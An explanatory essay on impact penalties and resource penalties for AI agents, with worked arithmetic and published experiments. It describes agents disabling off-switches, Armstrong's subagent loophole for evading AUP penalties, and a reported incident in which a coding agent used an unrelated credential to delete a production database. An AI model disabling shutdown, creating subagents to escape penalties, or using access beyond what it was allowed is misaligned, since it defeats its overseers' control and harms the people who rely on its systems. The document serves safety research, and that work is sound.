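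The two research groups wrote their experiments separately. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, an Alignment Forum summary of the DeepMind work, reports that the results were similar except in the off-switch test with the starting-state baseline. In that case, Krakovna's agents left the switch alone and Turner's disabled it.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives a slightly different reason for penalizing any change, which is that doing so helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

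These results support penalizing gains, but they involve off-switches, not purchases. They also show why penalizing resource acquisition can't fully make up for a decrease-only penalty's failure to penalize gains. An agent that disables its off-switch hasn't acquired any servers, so a per-server penalty wouldn't affect that choice.

### Penalizing only gains in the agent's own ability

In 2020, Turner proposed a version of AUP that drops the penalty on losses and is meant for much more capable agents. He worried that such an agent might find a way to become far better at its own goal, *R*, without changing its measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. He therefore used *R* itself as the auxiliary reward, so that any gain in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal would change the measure.

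This created a different kind of double counting. The attainable utility of an action includes the action's immediate reward, so a penalty on changes in the attainable utility of *R* also applies to doing the task. Suppose that converting a file earns the server agent a reward of 1 this hour, and that its discounted future reward is 9 either way. The attainable utility of *R* is then 10 if it converts the file and 9 if it does nothing. The difference is 1/9 of the value of doing nothing, although the agent has gained no power. The penalty cancels part of the task reward, even though the action involves no resource and no harm.

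Turner fixed this by leaving out the immediate reward and comparing only the value of the states that follow. In the file example, the penalty then falls to zero. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the fix is safe only if it is safe for an agent to maximize its immediate reward, because the penalty no longer restrains that.

Turner's final version of the penalty was

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s'_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s'_\varnothing)],\;0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

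where V<sub>R</sub> is the most reward the agent could expect from a state, and *s′<sub>a</sub>* and *s′<sub>∅</sub>* are the next states after acting and after doing nothing. The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Turner replaced the old denominator because it made the penalty shrink as the agent became more powerful.

He removed decreases from the penalty because an agent rewarded by *R* already has an incentive to preserve its ability to get that reward, and because many cautious plans lower that ability, for example by using up a one-time opportunity. In the shutdown test, model-free AUP had disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. With the new equation, the agent did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

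The equation penalizes the server agent for gaining useful servers but not for using them up, as in the increase-only column of the first table. However, the new denominator changes how the penalty depends on quantity. If the lease is the best action available this hour and brings no immediate reward, the numerator and denominator both measure the advantage of taking it, and their ratio is 1/γ, or about 1.1 with γ = 0.9. The ratio would be the same for an offer of 400 servers. (This follows from the equation, but Turner doesn't derive it.) Adding a penalty per server acquired would still penalize gaining servers twice, but it would also make the total depend on how many the agent takes.

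### Gaining resources and using them

In 2021, a reader asked Turner how an agent with this penalty could ever do anything clever. The reader imagined a paperclip maker that, in the next step, can only start moving its arm toward some wire. Moving the arm earns no immediate reward, so the agent might stay still to minimize its impact. Turner replied that the agent maximizes reward over time, so it can take steps that earn reward later. But he agreed that the penalty might be severe. Moving toward a goal makes the goal easier to achieve, so the equation penalizes progress, which he considered a flaw.

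Turner also said he had intended the agent to carry out plans with its current level of resources and face a serious penalty for gaining more. He compared this to someone who starts at 1,050 feet above sea level and may walk anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. He said the equations didn't fully capture this idea, and he was pessimistic about finding a simple way to make them do so.

The reader hadn't considered the distinction between gaining and using resources, but objected that an agent can also do great damage with what it already has. For example, it might build self-replicating machines that turn the whole world into paperclips. With only paperclips left to work with, the agent could end up with less power than before, so a penalty on gains in the agent's ability might miss the catastrophe. The reader thought that AUP with many auxiliary goals would probably handle this case.

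This objection shows why a consumption penalty adds something to an increase-only penalty. A penalty per ton of material would apply to the paperclip plan even if the agent gained no power, as long as it also covered the material used by the agent's machines.

By the time of this exchange, Turner had come to think that penalizing the agent's average gain across goals gives more sensible incentives than penalizing gains at its own goal. But the average gain can be calculated in two ways when the agent swaps one resource for another. If the designer discards losses before averaging, the server lease has a ratio of 36/180 = 0.20. If the designer adds up gains and losses and penalizes only a positive total, the ratio is (36 − 18)/180 = 0.10, and the same acquisition cost overlaps with a smaller penalty.

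Turner still thought there might be a good way to penalize an agent for becoming better at its own goal. But he says in his 2022 thesis that he doesn't present an approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

### Charges that repeat over time

Even without a resource term, an impact penalty can penalize the same change repeatedly. With a fixed inaction baseline, the agent that rescues the vase receives a penalty at every step for as long as the vase stays intact. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline partly to stop this repetition.

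In the fuel example with a fixed baseline, the agent with 10 extra units receives a penalty of 0.049 at each of the five steps, or 0.244 in total, instead of 0.049 once. When it burns the extra fuel, its stock matches the comparison world's again and the penalty falls to zero.

The overlaps in the first table therefore change with a fixed baseline:

- A holdings charge overlaps with an any-change or increase-only penalty at every step, since both apply for as long as the agent has the extra fuel.
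- A consumption charge on the extra fuel no longer overlaps with a decrease-only penalty, because burning that fuel only returns the agent to the stock it would have had anyway.
- If the agent instead burns 10 of its original 100 units, a decrease-only penalty of 0.051 applies at every later step, while the consumption charge applies only once.

Direction and baseline also interacted in the vase experiments. With a fixed baseline and no discounting, the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt under the any-change version of relative reachability, but not under the decrease-only version. Rescuing the vase had only made more states reachable, so the decrease-only version gave the agent no penalty to undo.

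The stepwise baseline has its own problem, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent simulates doing nothing after opening the door, foresees the broken vase and incurs a penalty for it, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the new default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode, so that the agent has a reason to close the door.

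A lease that renews automatically would create the same problem. The stepwise penalty for signing it would include the effects of later renewals, and the agent would gain nothing from cancelling. A holdings charge would give it a reason to cancel, because that charge stops when the agent gives up the servers.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good idea. She distinguished good offsetting, such as closing the door, from bad offsetting, such as putting the rescued vase back on the belt. She thought the task reward could prevent bad offsetting, for example by rewarding the agent for every step the vase is intact.

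Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, see three drawbacks in that solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept other side effects. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory, since the stepwise one removes all offsetting and the fixed one permits both kinds.

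Doing nothing isn't always safe or neutral, as when an agent is driving a car on a highway. It can also use resources. If the operator's two servers use electricity even when idle, that electricity is part of the inaction baseline and adds nothing to the impact penalty. A resource penalty on total consumption would include it, so the two penalties overlap only on the electricity the agent uses beyond the idle amount.

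Krakovna told AXRP that the choice of baseline was still an open question. A fixed baseline becomes less relevant the longer an agent runs, because the world in which it never acted grows less like the real one. She suggested that the baseline could reset whenever the agent completes part of its task, although she called this ad hoc. With such a baseline, a holdings charge on leased servers would overlap with an any-change penalty at every step until the next reset, after which only the holdings charge would continue.

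## What the double charge does to the agent's choices

When both penalties respond to the same change, the agent loses more reward for that change than the designer intended. It may then refuse useful plans because the total penalty is too high, or do the same job in a different way, sometimes with a larger impact. Scaling both weights down fixes the refusals but can still leave the agent with the wrong plan.

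### When impact is proportional to resource use

Suppose every unit of resource adds exactly k to the impact penalty, and nothing else adds to it. Then I = kC, and the two penalties combine into one:

$$\lambda I+\mu C=\Big(\lambda+\frac{\mu}{k}\Big)I$$

The agent acts as if it had a single impact penalty with a weight of λ + μ/k. This follows from algebra on the combined objective and is not a published result. With λ = 1, μ = 0.5 and k = 0.25, the effective weight is 1 + 2 = 3. In the example of the server lease that the finance department pays for, the four servers have an impact of 0.20, so k is 0.05, and weights of λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.02 give an effective weight of 0.9.

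An effective weight of 3 makes the agent too cautious if the designer meant it to be 1. If a plan earns 0.5 and has an impact of 0.3, an agent with a weight of 1 gains 0.2 and goes ahead. With a weight of 3, it would lose 0.4, so it does nothing. The higher weight also makes the agent favor small plans over large ones. If one plan earns 1 with an impact of 0.3 and another earns 0.5 with an impact of 0.1, the agent chooses the first when the weight is 1 (0.7 to 0.4) and the second when the weight is 3 (0.2 to 0.1).

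The designer can fix all of this by dividing both weights by three. The effective weight is then 1 again, and the agent makes the same choices as it would with the intended impact penalty alone. In a related result, Turner and colleagues proved that multiplying AUP's task reward and λ by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With a resource term, the designer has to multiply μ by that number too.

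A single rescaling works only if k is constant, and under AUP with SCALE k varies. In the earlier example, where attainable utility grew with the square root of the agent's stock, k was about 0.005 for an agent with 100 units and 0.0005 for one with 1,000. With λ = 0.67, a resource weight of μ = 0.00335 doubles the first agent's charge per unit but makes the second agent's eleven times what the impact penalty alone would impose. Halving both weights would correct the first agent's charge but leave the second's more than five times too high.

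Exact proportionality occurs in a published experiment. Krakovna and colleagues tested the simple measure that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. In their sushi level, the agent can never return to the starting state, so when that state is the baseline, the penalty is always at its maximum. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes this as equivalent to a movement penalty, because the agent loses the same amount at every step whatever it does.

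Another of Krakovna's levels also has an explicit movement penalty of 1 per step. The agent has to push a box out of the way to reach its goal, and moving the box in any direction makes the starting state unreachable. With the starting state as the baseline and an impact weight of β, the agent therefore loses 1 + β on each step after the push. The larger penalty gives the agent more reason to finish quickly but no reason to keep the box out of the corner. In the experiments, it took the short route and pushed the box into the corner.

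### When the careful plan uses more resources

Impact and resource use are usually only partly correlated. Suppose the server agent can convert the video archive in two ways. The careful plan rehearses the conversion on copies and keeps a backup. The quick plan overwrites the original recordings. Both earn a reward of 1, but the careful plan has an impact of 0.2 and uses 0.6 units of computing, while the quick plan has an impact of 0.5 and uses 0.1 units. Doing nothing earns 0 and incurs no penalty. The table shows the net reward for each plan. (The numbers are hypothetical, and the results follow from the combined objective.)

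| Impact weight λ | Resource weight μ | Careful plan | Quick plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Careful |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Quick |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Quick |
| 2 | 2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | Nothing |
| 1.9 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.05 | Careful |

Without a resource term, the agent chooses the careful plan. Adding a resource weight of 1 makes it choose the quick plan, which has two and a half times the impact. A designer who added the resource term for extra safety would therefore get a less safe agent.

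The careful plan has 0.3 less impact than the quick one but uses 0.5 more computing, so the agent prefers it only if 0.3λ is greater than 0.5μ, which means μ must be less than 0.6λ. Multiplying both weights by the same number doesn't change that comparison, so rescaling doesn't help. Halving the weights makes both plans more attractive, but the agent still prefers the quick one, and doubling them makes both plans worse than doing nothing.

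The designer could raise λ alone, but only within a narrow range. Without a resource term, the agent chooses the careful plan at any λ between 0 and 5. With μ = 1, it does so only if λ is between about 1.67 and 2. It chooses the quick plan below that range and does nothing above it. If μ is more than about 1.07, no value of λ works, because any λ high enough to rule out the quick plan also makes the careful plan worse than doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proves more generally that if there are finitely many states and actions, and every alternative to the baseline action carries some penalty, an agent with an AUP-style penalty always takes the baseline action once the penalty's weight exceeds some finite value.

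The two effects can be separated by splitting resource use into the amount that matches the plan's impact, I/k, and a remainder *e*, which can be negative:

$$C=\frac{I}{k}+e,\qquad \lambda I+\mu C=\Big(\lambda+\frac{\mu}{k}\Big)I+\mu e$$

The first part of the total is impact multiplied by the higher effective weight from before. The second part, μ*e*, penalizes plans that use a lot of resources for their impact and favors plans that use few. For example, with k = 0.5, the careful plan's impact would correspond to 0.4 units of computing, but the plan uses 0.6, so *e* is 0.2. The quick plan's impact would correspond to 1 unit, but the plan uses only 0.1, so *e* is −0.9. With λ = μ = 1, the effective weight on impact is 3, which gives the careful plan an advantage of 0.9. The μ*e* terms give the quick plan an advantage of 1.1, so it wins by 0.2.

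A designer who measures the correlation between resource use and impact across many tasks could easily miss this problem. Large projects tend to use more resources and change more of the world than small ones, so the overall correlation may be strongly positive. But the agent often has to choose among different ways of doing one job, and there the correlation can be negative, since many precautions use extra resources to reduce impact.

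The quick plan can be the right choice if μ reflects the actual price of computing, because the rehearsal and backup might cost more than they are worth to the operator. But if the designer chose μ to limit the agent's power, the agent gives up a reduction in impact to avoid a second penalty for the same harm.

### Why checks, backups and simulations go first

Precautions are especially vulnerable to a resource penalty. They use resources every time, usually add nothing to the task reward, and prevent harm only occasionally. A precaution is worth taking only if

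$$\lambda\,\Delta I+\Delta R>(\lambda k+\mu)\,c$$

where *c* is the resources it uses, ΔI is the expected impact it prevents, not counting its own resource use, and ΔR is any task reward it adds. The right-hand side includes both the implied resource price, λk, and the explicit one, μ.

Suppose the conversion job earns a reward of 1 and takes 10 server-hours. There is a 4% chance that it corrupts the original recordings, which would have an impact of 0.5, so the expected impact is 0.02. A backup takes half a server-hour and removes this risk. With impact weighted by λ = 0.5, the backup reduces the expected penalty by 0.01. We also assume that each server-hour adds 0.01 to the impact penalty, or 0.005 after weighting by λ.

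With no resource term, the agent makes the backup because the penalty for it, 0.0025, is less than the 0.01 it saves. If μ is above 0.015 per server-hour, the total penalty for the backup exceeds 0.01, and the agent skips it. The job remains worthwhile until μ reaches about 0.094, so between these two values the agent does the job without the backup. It drops the backup first because making a backup saves only 0.02 per server-hour, while converting files earns 0.1.

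This calculation assumes that the agent knows about the 4% risk. AUP calculates its penalty from the agent's own model or learned values, and if those assign zero probability to corruption, the backup doesn't reduce the measured impact. Even the implied resource penalty would then be enough to make the agent skip the backup. Simulations and test runs have a similar problem, because people often run them to find failures they haven't predicted.

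Checks can use a large share of a coding agent's computing. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs of AI agents fixing software bugs and used hidden tests to score the code after each command. Once one of its own tests had passed, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. This extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs in the agent program mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent.

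In mini-SWE-agent, the model then submitted the code it already had in 80–87% of these runs. Because such work rarely changes the result, a resource penalty would make it an obvious thing to cut. However, stopping early lowered the share of bugs fixed by 0.3 percentage points in mini-SWE-agent and 2.8 points in SWE-agent, where the model more often changed its code after a passing test. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping early helped because the later changes broke more fixes than they repaired.

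Some checks are wasteful. In a preliminary study for *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step of a coding agent's work raised computing costs to 2.32 times the baseline, with a success rate of 76.0%. Checking only 4% of steps raised them to 1.29 times the baseline, with a success rate of 76.6%. A resource penalty could encourage an agent to check selectively, but only if it can tell which checks matter.

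Training language models to give shorter answers is a similar case. Developers subtract reward for each extra token (a small piece of text), much as a resource penalty subtracts reward for consumption. *AALC* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a length penalty that stayed mostly inactive until the model was accurate enough. Compared with training on correctness alone, it cut the average answer to a set of math problems from 395 tokens to 288, while accuracy rose slightly, from 73.0% to 73.9%. The models verified their work less often and set fewer subgoals. On every benchmark, though, accuracy fell sharply below a certain length. Making the penalty ten times as heavy lowered accuracy from 73% to 71% and saved only about 30 more tokens.

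Less selective penalties did more damage. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on total answer length shortened the reasoning by over 56% on average but removed necessary steps, and accuracy on one math benchmark fell by 3.9%. A fixed penalty per step severely hurt results on a difficult math competition. In *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), directly rewarding shorter reasoning easily led the model to guess the answer without reasoning.

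These studies measured correct answers or working code, and none included an impact penalty. They support the claim that resource penalties discourage checking, sometimes too much. Too little checking could be harder to notice in an agent whose checks protect something outside the task. For example, skipping the backup would not lower the number of videos converted.

### What stronger penalties did in experiments

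As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to vary both the impact weight and the resource weight. The predicted change from careful to quick plans is therefore based on arithmetic. The evidence that excessive penalties cause inaction comes from experiments with other combinations of rewards and penalties.

Krakovna's box level comes closest to a test of the combined penalties. The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per step. The safe route takes slightly more steps than the one that pushes the box into a corner, so the agent had to give up some reward to reduce its impact. It took the short route without an impact penalty, and the safe one with either relative reachability or the attainable-utility penalty.

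Krakovna and colleagues kept the movement cost at 1, tried eight impact weights between 0.1 and 300, and reported results for the best one. That search can find an impact weight high enough to outweigh the movement cost, but it doesn't show what would happen if the movement cost rose while the impact weight stayed the same. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* varied the impact weight together with the discount factor, rather than the movement cost, and found that the impact weight mattered much more.

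In Turner's 2019 grid-world experiments with AUP, finishing the task was worth only 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. If a designer had added a penalty of 0.05 per step, seven steps would have added up to 0.35, and an agent that far from the goal would have done better to stay where it was. The two penalties would have added up without double counting, because the impact penalty at the goal is for ending the episode and the step penalty is for getting there.

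Turner and colleagues found that with low discount factors, AUP's auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so AUP substantially penalized any movement. A step charge would overlap with that penalty. It would also restrict the designer's choice of λ. With step charges totaling 0.35, the agent would finish only if λ were below 0.65, but small values of λ allowed the side effect to return in the crate level.

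**SafeLife.** *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing unwanted ones, and its side effect score measures how much it disturbs other patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with an impact penalty of λ for each cell that differed from its starting state, excluding the agent's own cell and its goals. The table shows average results in levels without random growth.

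| λ | Creation task completed | Side effects | Removal task completed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.35 | 76% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.33 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 42% | 0.21 | 70% | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 26% | 0.13 | 49% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.13 | 53% | 0.10 |

Wainwright and Eckersley judged λ = 1 to be a good compromise, although side effects were still common. With larger penalties, the agents tended toward inaction. An excessive penalty can make an agent fail at its task without making it safer. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a λ of just 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7%, and side effects didn't fall.

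They left the agent's goals out of the penalty because, they explain, penalizing the agent for changing goal cells would only reduce its reward for the task, which is equivalent to rescaling the reward or the penalty. This is a published example of the effective-weight problem. An agent earns 3 points for each new living cell in a marked place. If it also lost 1 point for changing that cell, it would earn 2. Apart from the extra point for reaching the exit, that is the same as leaving the reward at 3 and raising λ from 1 to 1.5. In the creation levels, task completion was 42% at λ = 1 and 26% at λ = 1.5.

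The equivalence requires every goal to lose the same share of its reward. Removing an unwanted cell earns 1 point, so a penalty of 1 would cancel that reward. In a level with both kinds of goal, the agent would still have a reason to create patterns but none to remove unwanted cells. Rescaling λ alone would not reproduce this.

A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. Their version doesn't divide by SCALE, so its λ values aren't comparable with those from the 2019 grid worlds. They increased λ gradually during training and compared four final values in an easy version of the creation task. The last column is the side effect score divided by the reward.

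| Final λ | Reward | Side effect score | Side effects per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AUP penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | Not defined |

The smallest penalty nearly halved the side effects and hardly reduced the reward. At larger penalties, side effects kept falling, but reward fell faster. The agent mostly did less of the task rather than doing it more carefully, and at the highest setting it stopped moving entirely. If an overlapping resource term raised the effective weight from 0.1 to 0.5, these results suggest it could reduce the agent's reward by about 60%. A designer who looked only at the side effect score might mistake this change for an improvement.

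*RLVP* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, an "inaction trap" in which a model learns to avoid penalties by doing nothing useful. When the researchers trained a model with a penalty but no reward for completing the task, its success rate fell to zero in every run. This is an extreme case of a penalty outweighing the reward.

*RLNVR* (2025) reports a problem closer to double counting. The researchers penalized a model separately for echoing text, repeating itself, lacking diversity, following certain patterns and giving empty responses. Most penalties were between 0.1 and 0.3, while rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. Some of the penalties probably overlapped, since a model that repeats itself also produces less diverse text, although the researchers didn't measure this. Together the penalties outweighed the reward, and the model fell back on echoing its prompts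 and other familiar text, one of the behaviors they were meant to prevent. The researchers restored the balance by cutting the penalties by 60–75%.

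## What each penalty catches that the other misses

A designer might accept some double counting if each penalty covered harms that the other missed, and to some extent each does. An impact penalty can apply to destructive acts that use almost no resources, and a resource penalty can apply to gains in power that an impact penalty fails to measure. But some harms escape both, and the agent may be able to look for them.

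### Cheap ways to do a lot of damage

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential problem in a test environment, found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete data held by the cloud provider Railway. That data turned out to belong to the live system. A single call erased the database and its backups in nine seconds. Railway later restored the data, but until then some rental firms couldn't find records for customers who came to pick up cars.

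No reasonable penalty on computing or energy use would have discouraged that call, but an impact penalty could have. For example, suppose the server agent deletes the log file that its third auxiliary goal depends on. That goal still yields 6 for the current hour but nothing afterwards, so its value falls from 60 to 6. The AUP ratio is 54/180 = 0.30, the same as for leasing four servers, while the resource term adds almost nothing.

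However, AUP penalizes this deletion only because the designer happened to include a goal about the log file. If the agent deleted a customer database that none of its three auxiliary goals depended on, neither penalty would apply. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests a way to choose more relevant goals. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep what it learned about each task. These tasks would become the auxiliary goals when the agent moved on to something more ambitious, so the penalty would cover broken vases, messes and damaged equipment. The paper offers this as speculation and doesn't test it.

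An AUP penalty calculated from the agent's own model might also have been small in the PocketOS case. After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed and hadn't understood the command before running it, although Live Science warns against reading such text as a real confession.

### Could an energy penalty be enough?

In one online discussion, a reader suggested penalizing the extra energy that an AI's actions consume, or the extra entropy they create. (Entropy, a physical measure of disorder, rises when machines turn useful energy into waste heat.) The reader had seen a talk on the flaws of penalizing how far the world moves from its original state, and thought an energy penalty would be harder to cheat because highly destructive plans typically use a lot of energy.

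Another participant objected, half-jokingly, that an AI with a strong enough entropy penalty would do nothing except rush to turn off the stars, because stars produce enormous amounts of entropy. The designer could avoid this by giving the AI no credit for reducing entropy production below the level that would have occurred anyway, but would then have to define that level, which is the baseline problem that impact penalties already have.

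The participant considered it a fatal objection that many policies add little entropy but still completely rearrange the world. Deleting a database is a small example, because the energy needed to erase information has little to do with how much people need it. The agent could also offset the entropy it creates by preventing entropy that would otherwise have arisen.

A separate discussion considered giving an AI a fixed allowance of 100 kWh to answer a question, enough to run a one-kilowatt server for about four days. One reply was that this is also enough to reorganize a lot of the world, and that the AI could even use it to create a new entity that does the work and brings back the answer.

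The person who proposed the limit answered that the word "total" covered this. But then the designer has to decide which energy counts toward the total, since even a tiny action eventually affects more than 100 kWh. One participant thought that every simple rule either leaves trivial loopholes or makes the AI responsible for a huge amount of energy that has little to do with the harm it can do.

An energy penalty can still help when the harmful plan uses more energy than the harmless one. A commenter on *Laziness in AI*, a forum post about giving AI systems a dislike of hard work, imagined an AI that values seeing smiles. It could say friendly words to everybody or wire everyone's facial muscles into permanent smiles. The wiring would take far more energy, so an energy penalty could lead the AI to choose the friendly words. The commenter distinguished this from an impact penalty because it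 limits the AI's effort rather than its effect on the world, though the two are closely linked. The commenter didn't expect an energy penalty to come close to solving alignment, since it would fail if, for instance, the AI found a less energy-intensive way to force people to smile.

### Power that the auxiliary goals don't measure

AUP assumes that an agent that becomes more powerful will also become better at its auxiliary goals. In 2020, Turner described how a very capable agent might break that link. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The agent builds a machine that monitors its behavior and, if it starts pursuing that goal, limits it to its original chance of survival. The agent can then gain as much power as it likes for its real task, and its measured ability to survive does not change, because the machine would stop it from using that power to improve its chances.

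A resource term could still apply, because it depends on what the agent acquires, not on what the agent could do with it. If the agent gained 400 servers this way, the AUP ratio could be zero, but a penalty of 0.02 per server would total 8, far more than the reward for a task worth 1. But if the agent gained power by persuading people, stealing passwords or finding a better algorithm, it might not acquire anything that the designer measures.

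Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, found a more general version of this problem, in which an agent builds a second agent, called a subagent. His simplest example is in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020). A robot is rewarded when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and any robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on. The impact penalty is meant to keep the robot from gaining this power.

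The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that no robot can reach without teleporting. The robot's ability to achieve that goal therefore depends on how quickly it can get to a teleporter. It starts two moves away from one, and with a large enough impact weight, it zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two moves away. The penalty works as intended, until the robot has materials for building a subagent:

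1. The robot builds the subagent without changing its own distance from a teleporter, so it incurs no penalty.
2. It then does nothing forever. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.
3. The subagent walks into an alcove, gains the power to teleport and goes straight to the blue button.

The robot prefers this plan if walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building the subagent. Turner replied that this was the main open challenge in impact measurement. In 2018, he had expected an agent to be penalized about as much for creating a powerful successor as for becoming powerful itself.

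The subagent's existence could affect the robot's auxiliary goal. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) explains how the robot could get around this by programming the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then do as it pleases. AUP calculates the robot's attainable utility as if the robot immediately started pursuing the auxiliary goal, and two idle turns give it enough time to do so without interference. The robot never actually pursues that goal, and nothing restrains the subagent after those two turns.

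Simulating a longer period of inaction doesn't necessarily close this loophole. The robot can program the subagent to preserve the robot's abilities as long as the robot follows the simulated policy, and to act freely once the robot does anything else.

Armstrong concludes that an agent can evade a penalty on its potential actions by restricting its own future actions. One way is to create a subagent. Another is for the robot to disable its ability to turn while walking, so that it can pass close to a forbidden button without being able to reach it.

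Extending the penalty to subagents is difficult because the designer would have to define what counts as one. The robot could roll a boulder toward the blue button instead of building another robot, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it wanted something else.

The subagent loophole also depends on whether the penalty applies to gains or losses in power. In *Subagents and impact measures: summary tables*, Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. He thinks this undermines the purpose of AUP more than that of relative reachability, which mainly tries to keep options open. Relative reachability never penalized gains, so a penalty on acquiring resources is the only protection against them under either measure.

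### Would a resource meter stop the subagent?

A meter has one advantage over AUP here, because it can count servers without anyone deciding what qualifies as an agent. It would penalize the robot for any metered parts and energy that go into the subagent. Whether it also penalizes the robot for resources the subagent uses later depends on whether the meter covers the subagent's use.

Suppose a job takes 100 server-hours and the resource charge is 0.02 per server-hour. The agent incurs a charge of 2 if it does the job itself. If it spends 10 server-hours creating a subagent that rents its own servers from another company, it incurs a charge of only 0.2. The resource term therefore gives the agent a *new* reason to build the subagent, even without an impact penalty. (This example and its numbers are hypothetical.)

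Measuring the whole system's resource use would avoid that incentive. In another forum discussion, a participant proposed a penalty on computing power, and someone replied that a subagent could do the work without the same restriction. The participant answered that the AI would run in a sealed box, where anything it created would use the box's resources and add to the penalty. The participant thought that if the AI could leave the box, the safety measures had already failed. Someone else replied that impact penalties were appealing because they might restrain an AI that *could* get out.

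For the same reason, the designer shouldn't define the resource term as a penalty on whatever the agent controls. Armstrong found that to escape a penalty on gains in power, the agent has to give up some control over its subagent, because otherwise the subagent's abilities count as the agent's own. A resource penalty based on control would stop applying at that same point. Metering resources by location, such as by counting every server in a data center or every payment from the operator's accounts, would keep covering the subagent until it left the data center or found its own money.

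A penalty on computing might also make loopholes harder to find. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* argues that such a penalty applies to the search for ways around the other penalties, so even a poorly specified measure may be slightly harder to exploit. This could matter if the agent needs a long search to find a loophole it can use only once, but it matters much less if the agent can reuse the loophole. If the loophole reduces the agent's penalty by 0.15 each time and the agent can use it a thousand times, the search is worthwhile as long as the penalty for searching is below 150. The penalty on computing also discourages backups and tests, for which the agent is penalized again on every job.

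### Why rich agents need a fixed price

AUP's penalty per unit of resource falls as the agent grows richer, because the penalty divides by what the agent could already achieve. The earlier sections treated this as a difficulty for setting weights, but it is also a reason to have a resource term, whose price per unit stays the same. The table uses the earlier assumption that attainable utility grows with the square root of the agent's stock. The impact weight is λ = 0.67, and the resource weight is μ = 0.00067 per unit acquired. (These figures, and the others in this comparison, follow from the published AUP formula but aren't published results.)

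| Agent's stock | Implied resource price | Price from the resource term | Resource term's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00335 | 0.00067 | 17% |
| 500 | 0.00067 | 0.00067 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.0000335 | 0.00067 | 95% |

The resource term is a small addition for the poorest agent and nearly the whole charge for the richest one.

The two penalties also limit growth differently. Suppose the agent's task earns a reward of 1, and the agent acquires resources in small steps. AUP's penalties add up to 1 when the agent has multiplied its stock by about 20, whatever its starting amount. An agent with 100 units could reach about 2,000, and an agent with a million could reach about 20 million. With the resource penalty alone, neither agent could acquire more than about 1,500 units before the penalty exceeded the reward.

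Whether it is better to limit the absolute amount of resources an agent gains or its proportional growth depends on the harm. If the worry is that the agent takes electricity and hardware from other people, the absolute amount matters, because losing a million units is worse than losing a hundred. If the worry is that the agent suddenly becomes far more capable than its operators expected, proportional growth may be a better measure.

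Turner gave a reason to worry about absolute amounts even when ability is the concern. On a scale where perfect success at a goal is worth 1, he thought an agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but that going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people. The easy gains come first, so each further improvement needs more resources.

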